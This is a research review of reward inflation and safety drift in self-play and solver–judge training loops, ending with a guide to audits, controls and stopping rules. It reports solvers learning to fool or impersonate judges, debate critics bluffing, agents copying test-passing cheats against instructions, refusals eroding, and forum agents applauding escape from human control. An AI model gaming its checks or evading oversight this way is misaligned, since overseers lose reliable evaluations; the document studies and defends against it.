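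Zhou credits the whole improvement to committing first, but two other things probably changed too. The commit-first judge accepts only an exact match, which the earlier judge did not require. The earlier judge was also limited to 256 tokens per reply, while the commit-first judge probably had more, since it solves 93% of these problems. A designer can adopt all three changes together, so knowing which one helped matters more for theory than for practice.

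For this method to work well, the judge must be able to solve the task, and the answers must be short enough to match. *Do Before You Judge* (2025), an earlier study of judges that answer first, likewise recommends the method mainly for judges that are accurate in the subject. On programming problems, where two correct programs can look completely different, Zhou found only a partial benefit. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

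The accuracy in the formula is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the solver gets wrong, and training the solver on the judge's verdicts can lower it. A solver that learned to reproduce the judge's answers perfectly would be right on 93% of the problems, and the judge would accept all of its errors, a false-positive rate of 100%. The gap would still be only 7 points, because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes an error itself. This guarantee is much better than any that the failed defences offer. In Zhou's training runs with this reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy did not improve.

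A commit-first judge is in effect an answer key written by a model. It closely resembles Co-RL, where each model's vote labels the other's answers, and peer prediction, where the second agent never sees the first one's answer. Partners from another model family helped in Co-RL but did little on Zhou's panel, perhaps because the Co-RL partner had to produce an answer, while the panel only had to approve one.

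### How far Zhou's result reaches

The gap reached 74 points only when Zhou suppressed the solver's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the models got 76% to 88% of the problems right and the gap was about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge was slightly too strict.

A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In one of the runs with reasoning, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play, but the gap was small because only about 16% of the answers were wrong. The gap can widen again on harder problems, where the same model gets more answers wrong. On recent programming problems, with reasoning allowed, Qwen3-1.7B passed the tests 30% of the time, and its verdicts were 28 points too favourable before any training. When Zhou selected the answer that the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap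 grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose from 27% to 29%.

The inflation also does not occur in every run. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and fell slightly in the other two, although the runs differed only in random seed. A single run without inflation is therefore poor evidence that a setup is safe.

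### Whether an opposing critic protects the judge

One could object that Zhou's judge heard only one side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum debate, so that an opponent can point out flaws the judge could not find alone. Zhou treats debate as a separate mechanism and does not test it.

The best evidence for it comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics as both solver and critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, much as in CoMAS.

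Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that level for much longer. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The steadier accuracy matters more than the 2 extra points, because without correct answers to check against, nobody can tell when to stop training.

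When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to impersonate the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its answers contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the solver's steps, which looks a lot like Zhou's anchoring. With a critic, the judge kept checking the solution step by step, which may be why the critic helps.

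Slower training may explain some of the critic's benefit. To keep the two-player version stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver without a critic, trained at the same slow rate, might also have taken much longer to start exploiting the judge.

Critics exploit judges too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default, and they prevented it by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, because it received no reward for agreeing.

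*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, without any training, when a critic helps a judge. It compared judges given only the solver's case with judges also given a critic's arguments, in five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. The critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them.

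Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics worked no better than no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by picking the answers that scored best with the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic, a fixed critic did reduce over-fitting to the judge on programming and formal proofs, and optimising the critic added no measurable benefit. Both results may be right, because picking the best of ten answers puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the solver can learn what a fixed critic always misses.

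Debate can also fail outright. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on a more elaborate version, in which one agent splits a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the agents can learn through training. But their model had 1 billion parameters and may have been too weak to play the game well.

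These results don't settle Zhou's case. Kenton and colleagues' solver started with an accuracy close to the judge's 67%, so it was initially wrong far less often than a solver that is right a fifth of the time. In Zhou's loop, the critic would be a copy of the judge, and Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that such a critic adds little. The critic could have an advantage if it were allowed to reason and the judge were not, but then it would be simpler to let the judge reason and answer first.

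A critic is more interesting when the judge cannot solve the task, because committing to an answer first then doesn't help. Kenton and colleagues came closest to this case by switching off the judge's reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and making claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic, although the solver used capital letters in the same way. These results all came from mathematics problems, where Kenton and colleagues could check who was right.

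## Whether safe behaviour survives closed-loop training

Besides teaching a solver to fool its judge on the scored task, closed-loop training can weaken behaviour that no reward measures. For example, a model may become less likely to refuse harmful requests after 20 rounds of setting and solving problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. According to their "self-evolution trilemma", a society of agents cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain as safe as it was at the start.

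### From missing samples to lost safety

Wang and colleagues describe safety as a probability distribution, $\pi^*$, over everything a model could write. A model in perfect agreement with human standards would have this distribution, which puts almost all of its probability on a set of safe texts. Nobody can write $\pi^*$ down, so it serves only as a point of reference. The agents' distance from safety in round $t$ is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t)$, where $P_t$ is the distribution that their training texts come from.

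In each round the agents write texts, filter them by a rule that depends only on their own current state, and retrain on the $N$ texts that remain. The system is isolated if its next state depends on nothing but its current state and chance. With $\Theta_t$ for the parameters of all the agents after $t$ rounds, this makes the process a Markov chain:

$$\pi^* \to \Theta_0 \to \Theta_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \dots$$

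Human standards shaped the starting models, $\Theta_0$, and have no other way in. The data processing inequality, which also underlies the peer-prediction theorems, then gives

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t).$$

The parameters can never carry more information about human standards than they did one round earlier.

Wang and colleagues use rare behaviour to get from "no more" to "less". A behaviour that appears in each text with probability $p$ is missing from all $N$ texts with probability $(1-p)^N$. Suppose one task in a thousand is a harmful request, which the solver refuses, so $p = 0.001$. The probability that a round contains no refusals is then 37% with 1,000 texts and 0.7% with 5,000. If refusals stay equally common for 20 rounds, at least one round without any is almost certain with 1,000 texts per round and has a probability of 13% with 5,000.

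A round without refusals does not directly maintain them. Wang and colleagues assume that when a round contains neither a behaviour nor anything similar to it, the behaviour's probability falls by a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small remainder. Each fall makes the behaviour more likely to be missing from the next round. When refusals are at half their original probability, 1,000 texts will contain none 61% of the time.

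### What the proof leaves open

The inequality prevents the information from growing but allows it to stay constant indefinitely. For example, the agents could train one network to solve problems and never change a second network that screens requests. This isolated system can improve while the screen loses no information. The inequality doesn't rule out such a system, though the screen might fail once the agents learn skills that its designers never considered.

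A model can also have information about human standards without obeying them. One that recognises every harmful request but always complies has as much of this information as one that recognises them all and always refuses. A model can become safer without any new information, by making better use of what it already contains.

The predicted decline therefore rests on the assumption about missing behaviour, but that assumption is not enough, because it covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. The simplest possible learner, which copies the frequencies in its sample, satisfies the assumption because a missing behaviour drops to zero. But in other rounds the behaviour turns up more often than expected, so its average share stays at exactly 0.001. Such a learner can still lose a rare behaviour for good, but it loses rare unsafe behaviour in the same way. If 99% of its texts are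 safe, sampling alone leaves the expected share of safe texts at 99%. For that share to fall, something else, such as a reward for always giving an answer, has to push towards harm.

Real networks are harder to predict because all tasks share the same parameters. Training on mathematics can therefore weaken or strengthen a network's tendency to refuse, even in a round that contains no refusals, and the only way to find out which is to measure it.

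Distance from $\pi^*$ is also a flawed measure of safety. A model that gave the same polite refusal to every request would be very far from $\pi^*$, because it would never write most of the texts that people consider safe. Wang and colleagues count that distance as a loss of safety. Closed loops tend to reduce the variety of a model's outputs, but that is a different problem from doing harm.

Finally, a KL penalty towards a fixed starting model makes $\Theta_2$ depend on $\Theta_0$ directly as well as through $\Theta_1$, which breaks the assumed chain. Information that the agents lost in one round can return in the next, up to the level of the starting model, without human intervention. One of Wang and colleagues' own remedies automatically compares the agents with the original base model every few rounds and partly resets them if they have moved too far. This requires a saved copy of the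 base model and a threshold, so a designer who keeps that copy already has a way around the trilemma as Wang and colleagues define it.

The paper's milder claim, that safety "cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity", does hold. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the trilemma as a constraint to design around rather than a universal law. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) still lists as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property.

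### Twenty rounds with Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues also ran two systems of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning, following the design of Dr. Zero. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, they tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, using a standard automated method for getting around refusals, and measured truthfulness on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

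With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The attack succeeded more often, and truthfulness fell. The attack's success rate rose more slowly against agents with a memory, but their truthfulness fell faster.

These results go in the predicted direction, but the starting score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well on the untrained model, so the test mostly measured a weak defence getting weaker. Wang and colleagues also do not describe a control run. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. To attribute the decline to isolation, the researchers would have to train the same model for just as long on tasks and answers from people and find a smaller decline.

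The system also probably was not isolated, because the original Dr. Zero relies on a search engine, and Wang and colleagues do not mention whether they removed it. The system with a memory fits the proof poorly because the proof is about retraining parameters, and this system instead changed what the agents read. The experiment is decent evidence that safety can decline in such loops, but it only weakly supports the trilemma as the explanation.

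### What Moltbook posts can show

The rest of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from striking threads they selected from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In one, agents joined a new religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrine for it. In others, agents applauded a call to break free of human control, added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, or worked on a compact symbolic language that people would struggle to read.

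Hand-picked posts can show only that agents sometimes write such things, not how often it happens, whether it became more common, or whether isolation caused it. Some of the paper's readings are also strained. In one thread that it classifies as a collusion attack, an agent published an access key, and others made jokes but also gave good advice, warning readers not to use the key and recommending that it be replaced at once.

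Moltbook was also open to human influence. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, according to an investigation cited in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), and the agents posted based on their creators' instructions. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that activity followed the operators' time zones.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to estimate how much people intervened. The agents' software activates them on a schedule, so regular posting suggests that an agent acts alone. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human prompting. Li traced six episodes that had spread widely online, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect measure because technical faults also make posting irregular, and Li found no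 link between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in its text. Even so, the findings give reason to doubt that agents produced Crustafarianism on their own.

Measurements of the whole platform are more useful than selected threads. *Form Without Function* (2026) classified 27.6% of posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but ten authors on the platform wrote a fifth of this material, and a single overall figure does not show whether the share changed over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined change directly and found that agents' writing shifted only modestly as they took part, and that talking to one another did not make them more alike. The study measured the content of posts rather than their safety, but it counts against the idea that the agents were steadily making one another less safe.

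### Training that changes the weights

Training changes a model's weights, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again or restores an old copy. A memory or a shared record changes only the context, the text a model reads before it answers. The trilemma is about weights, so the most direct tests of it compare models before and after self-training.

Shao and colleagues found that all the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models they tested responded less safely to harmful requests after training with Absolute Zero. When they repeated the training for 200 steps with two of the smaller models and tested every ten steps, safety trended downwards throughout. Absolute Zero's Python interpreter supplies no information about human standards, so the loop was closed with respect to safety, which makes Absolute Zero a fairer test of the trilemma than Dr. Zero.

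The self-written training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. SEAgent, a model of the same size that learned to operate a computer, also became less safe. It avoided phishing websites before self-training but clicked on them afterwards. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* reports that its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

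These comparisons also need a control, which *SEABench* (2026) provides by running the same tasks with agents that do not evolve. Only the self-evolving agent failed in 514 cases, and only the non-evolving agent did in 242, so self-evolution did increase failures. But if chance produced the 242, it probably produced about as many of the 514, so a before-and-after comparison could have wrongly attributed nearly half of the 514 to self-evolution. The benchmark also puts agents under deliberate pressure. Chen and colleagues call for tests of drift without an adversary, which would reveal more about ordinary use.

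Isolation is not necessary for a decline. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two messages, and the model trained on the winner. In the version below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems:

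| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encourages unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

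The paper's most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same measure fell for Llama. Across both models and two training methods, 18 of 20 measurements went up, so the direction is fairly consistent, but several of the changes are tiny. For example, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 pitches to about 13 across 1,024 test products.

El and Zou present this as a harm that comes with competitive success. Qwen's sales results fit that account badly, because its pitches won only half a percentage point more often than before. The fine-tuning itself may have made the model less careful. Training on randomly chosen messages would distinguish between the two explanations. The social media results fit their account better, because disinformation rose and Qwen's posts also won 7.5 percentage points more often. An audience that cannot check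 the facts will sometimes prefer a message with an invented detail, and training on the audience's choices then teaches the model to invent such details.

Self-play can also make models safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. A separate classifier decides whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender is rewarded for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

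The method improved safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In models that already had safety training, it cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95%. Training both roles also produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. Since the defender can always refuse, a prompt that drew a negative score would give one side a reason to change its strategy. An answer counts as safe if the classifier accepts it, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the classifier, and solvers have learned to exploit other judges.

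This result doesn't refute the trilemma, because the loop used an outside classifier, a supply of starting requests and a KL penalty, and so was not isolated. But it shows that repeated self-play need not erode safety when the reward measures safety. Absolute Zero's reward doesn't measure safety, which may explain its opposite result better than isolation does.

### Behaviour that changes with the context

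Safety can fall just as far when no weights change. Shao and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds on ordinary software problems and write down strategies that had worked. With these notes in its context, the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. Deleting the notes would presumably restore the rest, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned from them.

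Context can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct stayed safe for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the experience. By round 60 it was granting refunds freely. A designer who tests only occasionally is more likely to miss a sudden change like this than the gradual declines seen during Absolute Zero training.

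Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how such changes pass from one agent to another. The agents' weights stayed fixed in all 17 experiments, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so honest code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass the test, and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions, in which those that passed the tests were labelled "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

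Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it 96% of the time when the record listed it as accepted, and 68% of the time when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Approval encourages copying, but even a rejected cheat shows agents a method that works. The method was probably more tempting here than it would be in ordinary programming, because no honest solution to these problems could pass.

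One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from other agents also helped if they came early enough. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

Most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when agents no longer had the earlier conversation in context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055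 agents followed the rule.

### When context feeds back into training

A loop that trains on accepted work would also train on any cheating that was accepted. Clearing the record would then not be enough, because the habit would be in the weights. Vaid leaves open whether this produces lasting misbehaviour. Training on accepted cheating is the most worrying way for the two kinds of change to combine, since methods such as R-Zero and CoMAS train on outputs that other agents, or copies of the same agent, have approved.

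Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, propose several safeguards for self-play. An independent evaluator would rescore a random sample of outputs, and the program would withhold the whole batch if the two sets of scores differed too much. If the data showed signs of tampering, the program would block the source and return to an earlier copy of the model. The proposals are sensible, but the paper is a research agenda and does not measure safety over successive rounds.

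*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that changes both context and weights. The system studies an agent's past attempts and edits one part of its safety instructions or stored skills at a time. It keeps an edit only if performance improves and neither safety nor usefulness gets worse. It then trains the model to act on the new instructions, using a reward from a rule-based program and a KL penalty towards a reference model. With Qwen3.5-4B, the refusal rate on a test of harmful tasks rose from 29% to 84%, while success on a separate set of harmless tasks rose from 59.8% to 61.9%. The agent could not improve its score by lowering the standard, because the reward rules and the reference model stayed fixed during training.

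## How to test whether the rewards serve the intended outcome

When the scoring agents are also learning, designers need a fixed standard outside the training loop, such as SafeEvolve's rules, to tell improvement from drift. They should prepare most of the test before training starts, because it is easy to find a measure afterwards on which a run happened to do well.

### Choose a measure that no agent sees

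The designers first state the intended outcome as a claim that the results could contradict, such as "the solver gets more unseen school mathematics problems right". They then choose a measure that they never use in a prompt, reward or filter. For tasks with definite answers, this can be a hidden anchor like the one that revealed the flaws in Zhou's judge.

The anchor has to be large enough. If a share $a$ of $n$ audited answers is correct, the 95% margin of error is about

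$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 20% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±6.9 points with 128 problems and ±2.2 points with 1,319, the two audit sizes Zhou used. In a five-round run audited on 128 problems with three seeds, accuracy changed by +2.4 ± 3.5 points. Zhou calls this flat, but rewarding correct answers in the shorter loop raised accuracy by only 3 points, and an audit of 128 problems is too small to distinguish the two results.

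Measuring a judge's false-positive rate takes even more problems, because it depends only on the solver's wrong answers. If the solver is right 90% of the time, 128 problems yield about 13 wrong answers. An estimated false-positive rate of 50% then has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

The program that compares answers with the key also needs checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the right one.

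Finally, the measure should be specific to the task. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one Qwen3-4B-Base model write Python programs and predict their output. A filter normally kept only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. When they let in 40% of the failing programs, accuracy at predicting outputs ended at 0.4%. A mixed score that included easier and less related problems still ended at 32.9%, slightly above its starting value.

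### Work out the reward curve in advance

Next, the designers work out what the reward curve would look like if the agents learned nothing useful. In CoMAS, the combined reward averages 0.5 whatever happens. In some of Pu and colleagues' runs, each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 answers in its group that agreed with it. If 12 answers give one result and 4 give another, the average reward is 0.625. If all 16 agree, it is 1, even if they are all wrong. Without the filter, this reward was almost 100 points above accuracy within about 200 steps.

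A widening gap between reward and accuracy can be an early sign of a problem with the rewards. Letting in 5% of the faulty programs widened the gap on training tasks from 16 to 44 points, while held-out accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%.

### Run three controls at equal compute

Each control differs from the real run only in its reward. It starts from the same model and uses the same questions, number of answers and number of updates.

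- A correct-answer reward shows how much the model could have learned in that time. If it gains nothing either, flat accuracy is not evidence against the interaction reward.
- A random reward shows how much the model gains from training that contains no information about which answers are right.
- A frozen judge, used as the reward, shows whether letting the judge learn helps.

The designers should also have the frozen judge score saved answers from every round, as Zhou did, to check whether rewards rose during training because the answers became more convincing or because the judging standard became looser.

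Accuracy under a correct-answer reward is not always an upper limit. Without Pu and colleagues' filter, it ended below 1% because the training pool filled with programs that had no single correct output.

### Why random rewards can look like success

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Even a 20-point gain from an interaction reward on this model would therefore be no better than the gain from random rewards.

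They attribute the gain to clipping, the 20% limit on updates that CoMAS also uses. A token with a probability of 10% reaches that limit at 12%, but a token at 90% would reach it only at 108%, which is impossible. Random updates can therefore favour whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it does not run, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

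Later studies differ on the cause and on which models benefit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

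Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards also helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, but not the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Gains appeared even without clipping. They argue that strong models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong. If 12 of a model's 16 answers are right and a coin toss decides whether each is rewarded, six right answers and two wrong ones are rewarded on average.

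The newest evidence suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and tested them on synthetic arithmetic. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. The checkpoint from the end of general pre-training gained 0.6 points on average. One from slightly later, after some training on more selective data, gained 4.5 points on average. Its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, so publishing only that run would make random rewards appear to add 66 points.

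Another test replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a proposer's questions were good.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, and they found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. It therefore makes sense to run the random control several times on the same model and benchmark, compare the averages, and repeat the comparison with another model family and with problems newer than the models.

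*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such controls for a proposer and a solver that learn together, both starting from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The proposer writes questions and answers based on mathematical texts, and the solver earns reward for matching those answers.

| Version | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.6% |
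| Full method | 38.3% |
| Proposer frozen | 36.1% |
| Random solver reward, correct format required | 32.2% |
| Random solver reward, any format | 0.8% |

Random rewards combined with the format requirement gained 7.6 points, more than half of the full method's 13.6, though Zhang and colleagues stress the gap between the two. A control without that requirement would have made the method look much better than it was. Designers should keep the format check in the random control so that it isolates the value of the answers.

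Researchers can also change one part of the reward at a time. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a proposer reward like R-Zero's lowered validation accuracy by 2% in an Absolute Zero loop, which suggests that R-Zero's gains came from something other than that reward. Another test is to reverse the reward's sign. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, a model with 1 million parameters did worse than an untrained one when the generator's reward was reversed. If reversing a reward does no harm, the reward probably carries little useful information.

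### Swap the partners

Testing each checkpoint against all earlier ones exposes cycling but misses habits that work only among agents that trained together. To find those habits, designers should also train several groups separately and swap members between them, a test called cross-play. In one of the apple games, an influencer's walking signaled to its partners that apples had appeared. A partner from another run would not know this signal, so the group's score would probably drop.

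In cross-play for a solver and a judge, judges from other training runs score the solver's answers. If they accept far fewer answers than the solver's own judge does, this suggests that the solver has learned its own judge's quirks. The drop may also come from a harmless difference in format, and the anchor can help to show which explanation is right.

Stable acceptance by an outside judge is weaker evidence that the rewards serve the intended outcome, because judges share weaknesses. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, which was not involved in the Gemma-3-12B runs, judge answers from them. In two runs where Gemma had learned to exploit its own judge, the share of wrong answers that Qwen accepted rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other.

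### Repeat the safety tests and fix a stopping rule

Any round of training can change behaviour that none of the rewards measure, so the safety tests have to run in every round. They should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If none of 50 harmful requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, compared with 1% if none of 300 succeeds.

Chen and colleagues write in their survey of safety in self-evolving agents that a repair needs a stricter test than an attack. One success proves that an attack works, but a repair that passes one test may still fail once learning resumes. Designers should therefore continue training after a repair and test again.

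The stopping rule specifies the measures, the size of change that ends the run, the maximum number of rounds and the checkpoint to keep. It has to allow for repeated testing, because a check with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 independent rounds. The rule should therefore require a large change or two bad rounds in a row before the run is stopped.

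### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a team trains a solver and a judge, both copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics. The intended outcome is more correct answers, measured on 1,319 hidden problems. The solver earns reward when the judge accepts its answer, and the judge earns reward only for giving a readable verdict. The solver's reward curve would therefore reach 100% if the judge accepted every answer, including wrong ones.

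The team decides to stop if the judge accepts 10 points more wrong answers than at the start, if accuracy falls below its starting level, or if the refusal rate drops below 93%. It will then keep the checkpoint from the round before. These are the invented results:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts (the reward) | 60% | 63% | 66% | 77% |
| Correct answers | 40% | 44% | 47% | 48% |
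| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 37% | 38% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong answers the frozen judge accepts | 37% | 38% | 39% | 54% |
| Wrong answers that judges from other runs accept | 36% | 38% | 41% | 56% |
| Harmful requests refused, out of 300 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |

The reward rises fastest in round 3, when the rule ends the run. The frozen judge and the unfamiliar judges also accept many more wrong answers in that round, so the solver has learned to write convincing errors. The learning judge accepts even more wrong answers than they do, so its standard has probably loosened too.

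The team ran each control three times. By round 2, scores averaged 51% with correct-answer rewards, 46% with a frozen judge, and 42% with random rewards and a format check. Two repeats of the main run, which used the interaction reward, reached 46% and 48%. The interaction reward therefore raised scores by about 7 points, compared with 11 for correct-answer rewards, and random rewards account for 2 of those 7 points. Training the judge made no clear difference.

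Round 3 has the highest accuracy, but its 1-point lead is within the margin of error, so the team has no reason to break the rule. The team keeps the solver from round 2 and tests it once on 1,000 previously unused problems, where it scores 46%. The team decides to use this solver after more safety tests and to stop training against this judge. The next run will use a judge that writes its own answer first.

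### When an audit turns into training

A hidden anchor brings back the predefined judgement that interaction rewards were supposed to replace, so a system tested this way should not be described as free of human judgement. But people use the anchor's answers only to check whether the training worked, which takes far fewer answers than using them as rewards to update the model's weights.

The distinction between an audit and a reward disappears if people keep choosing checkpoints by their audit scores. Suppose a team trains four copies in each round, keeps the one with the best audit score and makes four new copies of it. After ten rounds, the team has selected one of $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible paths. No update used the answers directly, but the procedure is an evolutionary search with the audit score as its reward.

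Choosing a checkpoint by its audit score even once inflates that score. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 20% and each is audited on its own sample, the best score will average about 27% with 128 problems per sample and about 22% with 1,319. Zhang and colleagues' solver fluctuated between 61% and 67% on MATH-500 for most of its training, and their main table gives its highest score, 66.67%.

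Researchers should use one set of answers to choose checkpoints, report that choice, and reserve another set for a single final test. Changing a prompt or a reward after seeing audit results also leaks information, so the final set should remain unseen until those decisions are final.

A team with more known answers than its audit needs may do better to train on some of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Labels used in training become part of a predefined reward, so the audit needs different ones.

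### What to check without an answer key

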